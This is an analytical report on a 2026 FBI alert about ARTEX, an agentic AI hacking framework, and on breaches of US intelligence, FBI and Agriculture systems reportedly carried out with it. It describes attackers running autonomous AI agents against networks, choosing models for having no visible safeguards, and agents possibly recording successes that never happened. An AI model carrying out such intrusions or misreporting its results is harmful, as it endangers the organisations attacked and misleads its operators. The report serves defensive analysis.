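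It also asked victims to report connections from their networks to language-model services and unusual use of tokens, the units of text that model providers usually charge for. An unexpected bill could mean an attacker is running agents on the victim's account, as in the thefts of access keys that Amazon described. Connections alone are weaker evidence, because many organisations now use these models for ordinary work.

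Much of the advice for victims concerned Microsoft's cloud services and the ConnectWise compromise. The FBI told victims to save sign-in and audit records before removing unauthorised credentials and permissions. It warned against deleting affected applications as a first response, since this could destroy evidence and settings. It told ConnectWise customers to keep the affected connections disabled until the company explained how to restore service, and to search for the applications by ID number rather than display name.

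This advice conflicts somewhat with the warning about speed, because a victim who stops to collect records gives the attacker more time. Disabling an application usually solves the problem, since it cuts off access and leaves the records in place. The FBI's advice to disable the ConnectWise connections but not delete them follows this approach.

### Where the evidence came from

The FBI's numbered references show how much of the alert came from other people's research. Eighteen statements in the summary, the description of the tool and the list of risks have at least one reference, and the references are numbered up to ten.

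| Statement in the alert | FBI's reference numbers | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours | 2 | Microsoft's October report |
| The ConnectWise compromise involved more than 2,250 tenants | 2 | Microsoft's October report |
| More than 1,600 ARTEX consoles were visible online | 4 | Censys's internet scan |
| Attackers took data on about 67,000 people in South Korea | 6, 7, 8 | Reports on that campaign |
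| DeepSeek's Flash models dominated | 7, 9 | Analyses of attackers' installations |
| ARTEX exploits neglected systems | 1 | A single source |
| People with minimal expertise can run sophisticated attacks | 3, 9 | Two sources and no example from the FBI |

The FBI attributed none of these eighteen statements to its own investigations, so their appearance in an official document adds little evidence that they are true.

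The methods table does not identify any finding as the FBI's own. Any evidence of the FBI's own is most likely to be there, though, because the table's entries have no reference numbers. Details such as the 110,000 directory entries appear to come from records of individual break-ins, but security companies keep such records too. At least one method in the table, adding credentials to existing applications, matches what Microsoft had published about Storm-0940.

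The FBI was more explicit about its sources in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December. The bureau said that its details for recognising ARTEX were based on "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations". It may have had similar material in November and withheld it to protect a victim or a case, but judging by the published evidence, the November alert was mainly a compilation.

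The compilation was still worth publishing because it gave busy security teams the main methods and defences in one document, from an agency with no products to sell.

### DeepSeek's share

The FBI cites references 7 and 9 to support its statement that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on attackers' installations because they were capable, cheap and had no visible safeguards.

The finding is plausible. CrowdStrike had found ARTEX running mainly on a Flash model in the South Korean campaign, and it later reported that the espionage group VAPOR PANDA was also using DeepSeek. Todd mentions a study by the security company Check Point of the databases of ten exposed ARTEX servers. The FBI did not say how many installations its sources had examined or what share used DeepSeek, so "dominating" could be based on a fairly small sample. Attackers who leave their servers open to researchers may also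 differ from more careful ones.

The reasons are less certain than the finding, because they are analysts' explanations for the attackers' choice and the FBI cited no statement by an attacker. Low cost would matter less to the thieves in Amazon's study, who ran their agents on other people's accounts. The point about safeguards would need a comparison showing that other models refused the same requests, which the FBI did not report.

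An attacker's choice of model is also poor evidence of their nationality, because people in many countries use DeepSeek. The FBI's grouping can mislead on this point because it puts Grok, an American model, among "open-source or Chinese-origin models".

### From "enabled access" to "attempted sign-ins"

The FBI originally wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". A copy from 16 November has this wording, and gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026) and an article by Stanton repeated it the next day. On 19 November, the Salina Post, a local news site in Kansas, reproduced much of the alert in *FBI warning* (2026). In this version, the compromise had "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" the same number of tenants.

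The FBI very likely made the change. Salina Post credited the text to the bureau, and the rest is almost word for word the same, apart from new paragraph breaks and some missing reference numbers. A local news site would have little reason to rewrite one technical phrase, and probably would not have known what to replace it with. If gHale and Stanton were both working from the current version, the FBI revised the alert between 17 and 19 November.

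No FBI notice explaining the revision is publicly known. The simplest explanation is that someone noticed the original went beyond Microsoft's statement that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) had pointed out on 22 October, about three weeks before the alert, that Microsoft's claim was narrower than a headline about 2,250 hacked tenants. Microsoft or ConnectWise may have asked the FBI for a correction, but neither has said so publicly.

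The original alert said that attackers had a way into more than 2,250 organisations, but the revised text says only that they tried to enter that many. The number they actually entered could be much smaller. Coker reports that Microsoft saw the attackers at work in multiple customers' environments, so they did enter some, but neither version of the alert gives the number.

The change affects how serious the ConnectWise case looks, and it suggests that the FBI had no victim count of its own when it wrote the summary. The FBI's advice still applies, because an organisation needs to check its applications however many tenants the attackers entered. The earlier wording remains in news articles and saved copies.

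### How much skill an attacker needs

The FBI wrote that ARTEX enables people "with minimal technical expertise to conduct complex, multi-target operations simultaneously". If this is right, many more people can now carry out a serious attack. If ARTEX instead mainly helps people who are already skilled, defenders face more attacks from roughly the same groups.

The tool's design and AhnLab's laboratory test, in which simple instructions were enough, support the FBI to some extent. The FBI's table also includes techniques that normally take some training, such as stealing the keys that protect a Windows network's sign-in system. If the agents chose these techniques themselves, they supplied knowledge that the user might not have had. But the FBI does not say how much a person guided them.

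None of the well-documented attacks before the alert clearly involved a beginner. Storm-0940 had been active for five years, and VAPOR PANDA is an espionage group. The unidentified attacker in South Korea is the most likely to have been a beginner, but the main clue to their identity is a résumé for a security researcher, which suggests training if it is evidence of anything.

Later evidence also points to skilled users. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that used the tool to speed up their "existing workflows". They include Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into US telephone companies, and two groups with "Sleet" in their names, Microsoft's label for North Korean groups. The security company Huntress had its own records of the ConnectWise attack. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* found them consistent with Microsoft's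 account of an AI agent, and described scripted tools "steered by an operator". The FBI had suggested less human involvement, writing that ARTEX needs little interaction after the user has set an objective.

These cases may not be typical, because security companies follow established groups closely and have less reason to write about an unknown beginner, especially one who fails. Beginners may therefore be using ARTEX successfully without appearing in any report.

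Even the agents' own records would need checking. The Hacker News' *Amazon Uncovers AI Agent Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify, and Other Apps* (2026) reports that Amazon's study relied on records it captured with decoy servers. Amazon could not verify the results the agents reported, and had only moderate confidence that the agents were running on ARTEX. A beginner's agents might also record a success that never happened. Reed, citing SecurityWeek, adds that Amazon said the agents succeeded where basic security was missing. An unskilled user would probably do best against such targets too.

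The FBI's claim is therefore reasonable as a warning about what ARTEX could make possible, but the public evidence does not show that this had happened by 13 November. The evidence is much stronger that ARTEX lets capable attackers try more targets in less time, which was probably the more important danger for a well-defended government system.

### What the FBI left out

In its summary, the FBI identified only South Korean financial institutions and customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup as victims. It mentioned no breach at the CIA, ODNI or NGA, but it may still have known of one, since it normally deals with victims in private and would have had good reasons not to reveal an intrusion at an intelligence agency. An official who read the alert would have learned that government was a target, but not that attackers might already be inside a system used by several US agencies.

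The FBI also did not attribute the use of ARTEX to any state or named group, as Reed points out. This must have been a choice, because the Microsoft report it cited for the ConnectWise compromise had blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state. The bureau had named China only five weeks earlier, when it and nine other agencies, from the United States and six other countries, published *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA and NSA, 2026). That advisory also named a company, Integrity Technology Group, as having enabled the attackers.

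The FBI gave no reason for leaving attribution out of the ARTEX alert. One likely reason is that the tool has many unconnected users. Todd reports Microsoft's caution that ARTEX activity alone is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. Barracuda said of its own case that the match with the tool "tells us how the attacker operated, not who it was". Naming one country could have led security teams to look only for that country's hackers. In the post on X that Stanton quotes, the FBI referred to "criminals and state actors" but again named no state.

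The FBI's omission of failure rates is harder to justify. The FBI repeated Microsoft's figure for the fast intrusions in its summary but left out the same report's statement that most of Storm-0940's targeting had failed. Including both would have described the tool more fairly and still left plenty of reason to act.

The FBI apparently set no deadline for following its recommendations either, since the accounts by Reed, Stanton and Todd mention none. Some of the work, such as turning off an unnecessary form of sign-in, might take an afternoon, but a full inventory of a large agency's internet-facing applications could easily take longer than the eleven days between the alert and the first reports of the intelligence breach.

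## 13 to 24 November: whom the advisory reached

The ARTEX alert was public from 13 November and became national news within four days. But no public record shows that the people running the breached intelligence system received it, read it or changed anything because of it.

The alert's TLP:CLEAR label allowed anyone to read and share it but does not show who received it or read it. No list of recipients appears to be public, and the alert itself did not require anyone to act.

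### From the FBI's website to the national news

The FBI posted the alert on its IC3 website on Friday 13 November. Security teams had to be watching the site or hear about the alert some other way. Those that followed the trade press could have heard within hours, because Greig covered it the same day for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. On Monday 16 November, Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* that Google was now also warning organisations about such tools. gHale relayed the FBI's alert the next day on a trade site for industrial security.

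Most of the general public probably heard about the advisory on Tuesday 17 November, after the FBI's Dallas field office shared it on X. Stanton reports that the post had drawn more than 5 million views and 12,000 reshares. Those numbers are large for a technical document, but a view only means that the post appeared on somebody's screen. The figures don't show how many people opened the advisory, or whether any of them ran a government network.

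The coverage mentions a notice from only one field office, Dallas. Others may have posted the alert or emailed it to local contacts without attracting attention. Information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in an industry tell each other about threats, may also have passed it on. The coverage mentions no notice from these centres, but they often write only to their members, so this is weak evidence that they ignored the alert.

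By 19 November the advisory had reached local news. In Kansas, the Salina Post and a sister site in Hays reprinted much of it that afternoon. At about the same time, KSL's *Expert* in Utah said the FBI had issued the advisory "this week", although it was by then nearly a week old.

The coverage described the threat more fully than the defences. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) gave the list of targeted sectors and the three-hour figure but none of the FBI's recommendations, and Greig also left them out. Stanton listed several, while the Kansas reprint ended at the table of methods and linked to the original. An administrator who learned of ARTEX from the news would usually have had to open the FBI's document to find out what to do.

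### The outages of the same week

The alert came out during a run of technical failures that affected millions of Americans and continued into the following week. Microsoft 365 failed the day before the alert, and on the day of the alert the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours.

| Incident | Date | Cause given |
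|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 outage | 12 November | A technical issue, according to Microsoft |
| Nationwide ground stop | 13 November | Newly installed routers flooded the FAA's telecommunications system with data |
| Problems at major banks | 16 November | JPMorgan Chase reported a technical issue |
| Malicious code on websites using Optimizely | 16 November | Hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely's software |
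| Disruption to internal NSA systems | By 17 November | Scheduled maintenance, though the NSA did not explain exactly what went wrong |

The Optimizely case was a real attack. Stanton reports that it put malicious code on websites associated with at least 178 organisations, including CNN, Zoom and Equifax. People therefore had some reason to wonder whether hackers were behind the other failures.

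Many of them found the FBI's alert at the same moment and took it as an explanation for the outages. Laila (2026) wrote in *FBI Issues Global FLASH Advisory Warning About Cyberattacks Amid Widespread Outages* that the FBI had issued the alert "on Tuesday", and listed the outages alongside the alert. Someone reposted the article on the forum Free Republic, and two minutes later another user replied "Enemy action!" Raw Story went further and called the alert an "outage warning" in its headline, *'Seems like something': Questions swirl as FBI outage warning contradicts Trump officials* (2026). These are poor sources on ARTEX, but they show how some people understood the alert.

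The wrong date made the mistake easier to make, because an alert issued on 17 November would have looked like a response to the failures. The FBI published the alert before the trouble at the banks, and had almost certainly begun writing it before the Microsoft outage too, since a document with ten numbered references and a long table of methods takes more than a day to prepare.

The FBI tried to correct the misunderstanding on 17 November, writing on X that it had released the advisory the previous week because Americans needed to protect themselves "as we head to the end of the year". An FBI official also told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to the five incidents in the table. The official was unnamed and speaking early, but no public evidence has linked the tool to any of those incidents.

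Senior officials gave similar answers the next day at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing. It was meant to cover threats to the United States in general, but the outages took over much of it, according to the headline of Giaritelli and Deese (2026), *Cyber concerns and outages hijack worldwide threats hearing in Washington*. KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, an Associated Press report, quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as calling the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, was "98% confident" that foreign adversaries had nothing to do with them.

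Some lawmakers thought the separate failures had a common cause. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports Senator Mark Warner's argument that AI was finding software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to repair many systems at once. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times last year's number. The pressure to make so many repairs probably contributed to some of the outages. It explains the ground stop less well, because officials blamed that on the installation of new routers and did not mention a security repair.

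### What the outages did to the warning

The outages probably brought the alert far more readers, since a FLASH about web applications and cloud credentials would not normally interest the general public. ABC News and Newsweek covered it four days after publication, when the Dallas post was spreading and people were looking for someone to blame. *Shoppers were panic-buying after ground stop, tech outages, analysts say* (Miller, 2026) describes how worried the public had become by 20 November.

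The extra attention was less useful to security teams. They were dealing with outages and an unusual number of software updates, and the FBI was now asking for different work. A team could have installed all of Microsoft's November fixes without doing much of what the FBI recommended.

Officials said that hackers had not caused the outages, which seems to have been true, but this reassurance may also have led busy managers to conclude that the ARTEX alert was a false alarm. Someone stealing data usually wants the service to keep running so that nobody looks for them. The cause of the outages therefore had little bearing on whether attackers were inside a government system.

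President Trump also removed the cyber director after criticism over the outages and chose Clayton to fill the post temporarily. On 22 November Clayton appeared on several news programmes to calm the public, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). By then reporters were also asking about a hack of the FBI's national crime database. None of this shows that an agency neglected the ARTEX alert, but it was a bad time to ask agencies for extra work.

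Clayton leads ODNI, one of the agencies in the breach that the press reported six days after the hearing, and testified beside the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia. Starks reports that the officials saw no sign of adversaries using the time needed for repairs to carry out attacks. The testimony concerned the outages, so it does not contradict the later news and is poor evidence of whether Clayton knew about the breach. Starks's account of the hearing does not mention ARTEX.

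### How the alert could reach federal agencies

The FBI had used a broader channel five weeks earlier, when it issued the 8 October advisory on Chinese government-linked hackers with CISA, the NSA and agencies from six other countries. That advisory was much clearer about being meant for federal readers. The FBI, CISA and the NSA listed its intended audience, including government in general, the "Federal Civilian Executive Branch" in particular, and specific jobs such as vulnerability analysts and managers of security systems. The advisory gave CISA's round-the-clock operations centre as a place to report incidents, and a separate address for NSA clients.

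The FBI addressed the ARTEX alert mainly to organisations with applications exposed to the internet, self-service portals, cloud infrastructure, and connections to partners and suppliers. Defining the audience by the systems they run is sensible because the tool attacks many kinds of organisation, but it also leaves each agency to decide whether the description fits.

The alert may well have applied to the breached system, which intelligence staff used to analyse public and commercial material. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) that such networks are hard to protect because they need a connection to the public internet to do their work. Bernstein was describing these networks in general, and the design of this one is not public. Still, an operator who read the alert would have had good reason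 to check whether it applied.

A joint advisory would probably have reached more federal security teams, since CISA and the NSA would each have had a reason to promote it. The FBI has not explained why it issued the ARTEX alert alone. It may have seen less need to involve partners because the alert mostly compiled published research, while the October advisory drew on evidence from several FBI investigations. Speed seems a less likely reason, since the alert came out more than three weeks after Microsoft's report.

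The FBI issued the advisory alone, but it could still send it to other agencies, and CISA could still forward it. CISA had lost staff, however, and had been without a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025. Mullin told the committee that CISA could still do its job because of new technology, but did not say what the technology was. There is no public evidence that the staff cuts delayed the ARTEX alert.

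### Who had to act

The coverage mentions no binding directive from CISA on ARTEX between 13 and 24 November. On 1 December, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that CISA was offering guidance on such tools, much of it long-standing good practice.

ARTEX is also hard to address with a directive. The October advisory listed eight catalogued software flaws, the newest from 2023, and CISA could tell agencies to fix flaws like these by a certain date. The weaknesses in the ARTEX alert differ from one network to the next, so an order to find every forgotten application and excessive permission would be harder to write and even harder to check.

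It is also unclear whether a directive would have covered the breached system, given the exception for national security systems and some intelligence systems. The system was described as "unclassified", but the exception can cover unclassified systems too, depending on their legal category and who operates them. The Straits Times and Starks give neither detail for this system, and they do not say which office was responsible for its security. CISA may have had no power to order repairs, so it would be wrong to blame the agency for not ordering them.

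The CIA, ODNI and NGA were free to follow the FBI's advice without CISA's permission. Their managers could have ordered staff to follow it, and internal rules may have required staff to review FBI alerts. No such order or rule for this system is public.

### Whether the operators had the alert

It is unclear from the published accounts of the breach whether the operators had the alert, which neither The Straits Times nor Starks mentions. The CIA declined to comment to both, and NGA did not respond to the New York Times, whose article The Straits Times carried. An ODNI official said only that critical capabilities had not been disrupted.

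This silence is weak evidence that nobody warned them. Intelligence agencies rarely describe how they protect their networks, and the FBI normally contacts victims privately. The operators could have received the alert by email on 13 November, or a more detailed private warning earlier. They could also have been looking for ARTEX since October because of Microsoft's report.

The news had spread so widely by 17 November that somebody responsible for the system had probably heard of ARTEX, but that does not mean anyone checked the network for it. The agencies have not published the email records, which would show whether the alert arrived, or the system's maintenance records, which would show whether anyone searched for the traces the FBI had listed.

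## 24 November to 4 December: the intelligence-system breach and its link to ARTEX

The breach is much better established than its link to ARTEX. The New York Times reported the breach on 24 November, and the Associated Press, Nextgov and CyberScoop each confirmed it the same day with their own sources. The claim that the intruders used ARTEX came from some of the Times's anonymous sources. By 4 December officials were fairly sure that the hackers had ties to China, but no agency had published technical evidence about the tool or the attackers.

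### What reporters established on 24 November

The attackers got into a system that intelligence staff use to search public and commercially sold material. According to a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, the breach affected the CIA, ODNI (which coordinates the US intelligence agencies) and NGA (which analyses maps and satellite images). The evidence for NGA is slightly weaker, because it comes from two of the New York Times's sources, and Starks's reporting for CyberScoop confirmed the breach only at the CIA and ODNI.

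"Affected" is vague and may mean only that all three agencies used the system. The Times wrote that a hacker appeared to have got into "at least one government system", and no reporter wrote that the intruders had entered any agency's own internal network. Headlines saying hackers had breached the CIA therefore suggest more than the articles support.

The Times's sources said that the breach had exposed some unclassified information, but it was unclear what. The intruders could have read this information, but the coverage doesn't establish whether they copied any of it. Starks's source described the exposure as limited and said that "no other systems are currently at risk". The source also referred to "our classified networks", which suggests that they work for one of the agencies. Such a person would be well placed to know what happened, but might also want to play down the breach.

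All the sources agree that the attackers did not reach classified material. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a Nextgov article, cites one person who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. The Associated Press's source said much the same in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026). This is credible because US agencies keep their classified networks separate from the public internet, so breaking into an unclassified system would not normally give an attacker access to them.

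The agencies said very little in public. The CIA declined to comment to several news organisations, but one of its officials told the Washington Examiner that there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network" and that "the issue has been resolved", according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). An ODNI official said that no critical capabilities or classified systems had been disrupted. *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (Backus and Miller, 2026) reports that the FBI referred Newsweek to the CIA when the magazine asked about the breach.

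Both officials talked about disruption, which normally means that a service stops working, while the Times's sources talked about exposure, which concerns who could read the data. Both descriptions could be accurate, since staff often take a system offline to remove an intruder. An agency can also truthfully say that its important services kept running even if somebody copied a large amount of data. "Resolved" probably means that the intruders were out and the system was working again, and it doesn't imply that the agencies got back anything the intruders had taken.

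YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026) goes further and says that ODNI confirmed an intrusion. The ODNI official's published remarks don't mention one, so this claim is probably too strong.

### Why a record of searches can be sensitive

Most of the material in an open-source intelligence system is public or for sale, so a foreign government could get much of it without hacking. Some of it is still sensitive. The Times noted that information from data vendors can be highly revealing, especially when someone combines several datasets.

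How analysts use the material can reveal more than the material itself. Ben Bernstein of Huntress told Starks that the value for an adversary lies in "seeing what the CIA and ODNI are doing with it". A list of searches would show which subjects the agencies were following and, by omission, which they were neglecting.

Suppose analysts order satellite images of the same port every morning for a month and look up the owners of three ships that call there. Anybody can buy the images, and the ownership records may be public, but a foreign intelligence service that saw the searches would learn that the United States had become interested in the port, and when. Spy agencies use open-source data alongside their secret sources. If a secret report had prompted the first search, the date of that search might help the foreign service work out who had talked.

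It is not publicly known whether this system stored such records or whether the attackers got any. The breach was probably minor if they saw only collected news articles and images, but serious if they saw the search histories of three intelligence agencies, even though they never reached a classified network. The officials' statements are compatible with both possibilities.

### The dates, the way in and any contractor

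No agency has published the dates of the intrusion or its detection. The Times wrote only that the agencies had "recently" discovered the breach. They probably discovered it at least a little before 24 November, because several sources were already calling the matter resolved.

Two later articles appear to date the intrusion, but neither is reliable on this point. YAC News places all three government break-ins it describes in November. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), citing The Independent, says hackers attacked the CIA shortly after attacking the FBI in late November. Neither explains how anyone knows this. CNN reported the FBI breach on 20 November and the Times reported the intelligence breach four days later, so the dates in both articles may be those of the news reports rather than the attacks.

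How the attackers got in is also unpublished. Backus and Miller wrote on 24 November that this was unclear, and the coverage of 4 December doesn't explain it. The FBI's list of ARTEX methods includes plausible routes, such as a leaked password or a neglected web application, but it describes attacks elsewhere. If the attackers used ARTEX here, they might have used any of these methods or something else.

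No published account identifies a contractor. This matters because a private company may have built or hosted the system, and outside vendors sell some of the data that such systems contain. Nobody has yet reported evidence that a supplier was involved, though it is natural to suspect one after the ConnectWise compromise.

The agencies also haven't said how long the intruders were inside, how much they copied or who noticed them. An inspector general or a congressional committee may eventually publish some of this.

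### How strong the evidence for ARTEX is

The best evidence that the intruders used ARTEX comes from two news reports citing people close to the investigation. On 24 November, the Times reported that some of its sources believed hackers had used the tool, but it did not give their reasons. On 4 December, YAC News reported that officials had cited the use of ARTEX as part of their case against China. The second report is somewhat stronger evidence, since investigators had had more time and were now drawing conclusions from the tool's use.

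Starks and Cooper, reporting for other news organisations, confirmed the breach but did not mention ARTEX, so their reports add no evidence on this point. Cooper wrote that it was unclear who was responsible. The many articles about ARTEX and the CIA that appeared from 4 December mostly retold the second Times report, so their number is not a reason to be more confident.

Attackers had already targeted government organisations with ARTEX, so its use against a US government system would not have been surprising. This is some indirect support for a link to the breach, but it is weak evidence of what happened in any one case.

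No technical evidence from the intelligence system is public. The agencies have not released network addresses, file names, log entries or a forensic report. Investigators may have evidence as good as the files CrowdStrike found in South Korea, since a tool as noisy as ARTEX should leave many traces. For example, a connection from the breached system to a server running an ARTEX console would be hard to explain unless the intruders had used ARTEX.

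They may also have weaker evidence, such as a rapid series of commands that looks like the work of an AI agent. Several other tools could produce such a series, and even Amazon, with records from its own decoy servers, was only moderately confident that it had seen ARTEX.

The intruders probably used ARTEX, because officials would have had little reason to name it without some evidence. But the claim depends on the judgment of unnamed people, and nobody outside the investigation can check their evidence.

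### Why officials suspect China

On 24 November investigators did not know who was responsible. Two of the Times's sources said that some initial signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested China. By 4 December officials thought that hackers affiliated with China had most likely carried out the breach.

Accounts of that second report describe the officials' confidence differently. Inquisitr says they were "quite confident" about the intelligence system, while IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) quotes the Times as saying they were "more confident", which means only that their confidence had grown since November, when it was low. US intelligence agencies normally grade their formal judgments as low, moderate or high confidence, and neither phrase clearly matches a grade.

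According to YAC News, the officials relied on ARTEX, on other forensic details and on the choice of targets.

ARTEX is the weakest of these clues. A clue helps identify a suspect only if that suspect is much more likely than others to leave it, and many people could have used ARTEX. A Chinese engineer wrote the program, but anyone could download it until October, and copies are still circulating. Of the six groups that Microsoft has named as ARTEX users, YAC News counts two as Chinese state hackers, two as North Korean and two as criminal, including one in Cambodia. If an attacker were equally likely to be any of the six, the chance that it was a Chinese state group would be one in three. Excluding the criminals, who are unlikely to look for money in an intelligence system, would raise the chance to one in two. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the groups are not equally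 active and Microsoft can list only the ones it has noticed. A hacker who wanted investigators to blame China would also have a good reason to pick a Chinese tool.

The use of ARTEX in the government breaches is some evidence of Chinese involvement, but the New York Post, as reported by Inquisitr, overstated it by calling it a major sign. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told the Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool. IANS reports that in October CrowdStrike described a group connected to China using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Hackers linked to China were therefore already using it to spy on governments, which makes them reasonable suspects but doesn't rule out anyone else.

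The officials have not disclosed the other forensic details, which could be the strongest evidence or add very little. If the intruders had used a server or software that investigators had previously traced to a Chinese group, the case would be fairly good.

The only outside research connected with the case comes from SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, which examined a server that the hackers appeared to be renting. According to YAC News, activity on the server matched working hours in China. This is modest evidence of where the hackers were, because clocks in North Korea and Cambodia, where other known ARTEX users are based, differ from China's by only an hour. ARTEX's agents can also run all night, so the pattern presumably reflects when a person was giving them instructions, and people can choose their hours. Breaks on Chinese public holidays would be more distinctive, but the press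 accounts mention none. They also don't make clear which of the government breaches, if any, the hackers carried out from this server.

The choice of target supports the officials' claim more strongly for the intelligence system than for the other targets. Information about what American analysts are studying is valuable to a foreign government and hard for a criminal to sell, but it would interest Russia, Iran or North Korea as well as China.

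Officials and researchers also told the Times that it was unusual for Chinese hackers to succeed in so many places at once. According to Constantin, the officials think AI most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. This is plausible, given what the tool is for. Another possibility is that different attackers downloaded the same free program and carried out the breaches separately. In that case, evidence about one of them would be of little help in understanding the rest.

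Even if the officials are right, "China-affiliated" is a broad term. They did not say whether they meant China's main civilian intelligence service (the Ministry of State Security), its military or a private contractor. In August the US Justice Department said a company in Nanjing had run hacking platforms for both the ministry and the military since at least 2018. Such a company might carry out an intrusion on direct orders from the government, or on its own initiative in the hope of selling the results.

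No US agency had publicly blamed anyone by the evening of 4 December. CISA declined to comment to Reuters on the Times's report, and the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The investigation may not have finished. The government may also have waited for diplomatic reasons, since President Trump held a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November. Shortly before the summit, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us." No official has publicly given either explanation for the delay.

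Formal statements can be wrong too. According to YAC News, the Justice Department had to correct its August announcement about the Nanjing company to say that hackers had used the company's tools to target the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them. The department could correct the claim because it was specific and made in the department's name, whereas it is much harder to hold anyone to an anonymous remark in a newspaper.

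### China's response

Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposes "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China" and the spread of disinformation for political purposes. Liu also urged countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity. The embassy had not published a separate statement by the evening of 4 December.

Liu was clearly rejecting the accusation, but the published parts of the statement don't address the intelligence system, ARTEX or SpyCloud's research. The embassy used similar language in August, and Beijing routinely denies Western allegations of hacking. The embassy would probably have issued a similar statement whether or not Chinese hackers were responsible, so the denial is poor evidence either way.

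### The FBI database and the Agriculture Department

In its second report, the Times linked two other government breaches to ARTEX. Its 24 November article had mentioned both without linking either to the tool.

| Breached system | When it became public | Official confirmation | Reported link to ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis system | 24 November | A CIA official acknowledged a "disruption" | Some sources on 24 November, and officials on 4 December |
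| FBI's National Crime Information Center | 20 November | None from the FBI, but President Trump and Jay Clayton discussed it | Some officials and experts considered it likely on 4 December |
| Agriculture Department's farm payment system | 20 November | The department confirmed a cyber threat | Some officials and experts considered it likely on 4 December |

CNN reported on 20 November that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center, a nationwide database through which local, state and federal police share information about suspects. Trump seemed to confirm the breach the next day, telling Fox News "it's not good – I don't like that". Clayton said on 22 November that the bureau was dealing with an incident "in the ordinary course".

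If the link is right, hackers used ARTEX against the FBI, which had warned others about the tool. But officials seem less sure about this case than about the intelligence-system breach. Inquisitr describes them as quite confident that China-affiliated hackers broke into the intelligence system, but says only that such hackers "likely" used ARTEX to attack the FBI database. The reported link concerns only the database breach, one of two the FBI has suffered in recent months.

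The target is also weaker evidence of who the attacker was. A foreign spy service might want to know whether American police were looking for one of its agents, but a criminal could have a similar interest in the database.

The Agriculture Department's case has the clearest dates. Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026) cites an NBC News report of 20 November that hackers had attacked the department earlier that week and reached a system used to pay farmers. A department employee told the Times that the department had discovered an incident that week and that some internal applications had gone offline as a result. This puts the detection between about 16 and 20 November, a few days after the FBI's alert, but the hackers may have got in before that week without anyone noticing.

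On 20 November, the department acknowledged that its applications for paying farmers were offline because of a cyber threat. This leaves open whether the hackers broke the applications or staff shut them down as a precaution. None of the accounts mentions stolen money. But a payment system is a more obvious target for a thief than for a spy, so the choice of target adds little to the case against China.

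The Times wrote that it was unclear how serious any of the three breaches was, or whether the activity had gone beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns. Attackers who run ARTEX against hundreds of organisations may get into a system only because it was easy to enter, and its owner could then mistake the break-in for a carefully planned one.

No public report appears to link ARTEX to the separate incident at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. IANS, Constantin and YAC News all describe the same three breaches in their summaries of the Times's 4 December findings, and the FinCEN incident is not among them.

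## 30 November to 5 December: the warnings issued after the disclosure

In the two weeks after the press reported the intelligence breach, CISA and the FBI told organisations to prepare for AI attack tools in general, not just ARTEX. On 30 November, CISA issued an alert and the FBI began a three-month campaign called Countershift. The FBI published a second announcement on 5 December. The main change from the advice of 13 November was that computers should cut off a suspected intruder before people check the decision. Neither the alert nor the announcement names a victim, so they add no direct evidence about the breach at the CIA, ODNI and NGA.

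### CISA's alert

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five tools: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. It came out 17 days after the FBI's first advisory, which had covered only ARTEX, and 40 days after Microsoft's report on the ConnectWise attack.

Its most important news was that CISA had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such tools in the United States. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. In November the FBI had said only that attackers were targeting the government sector.

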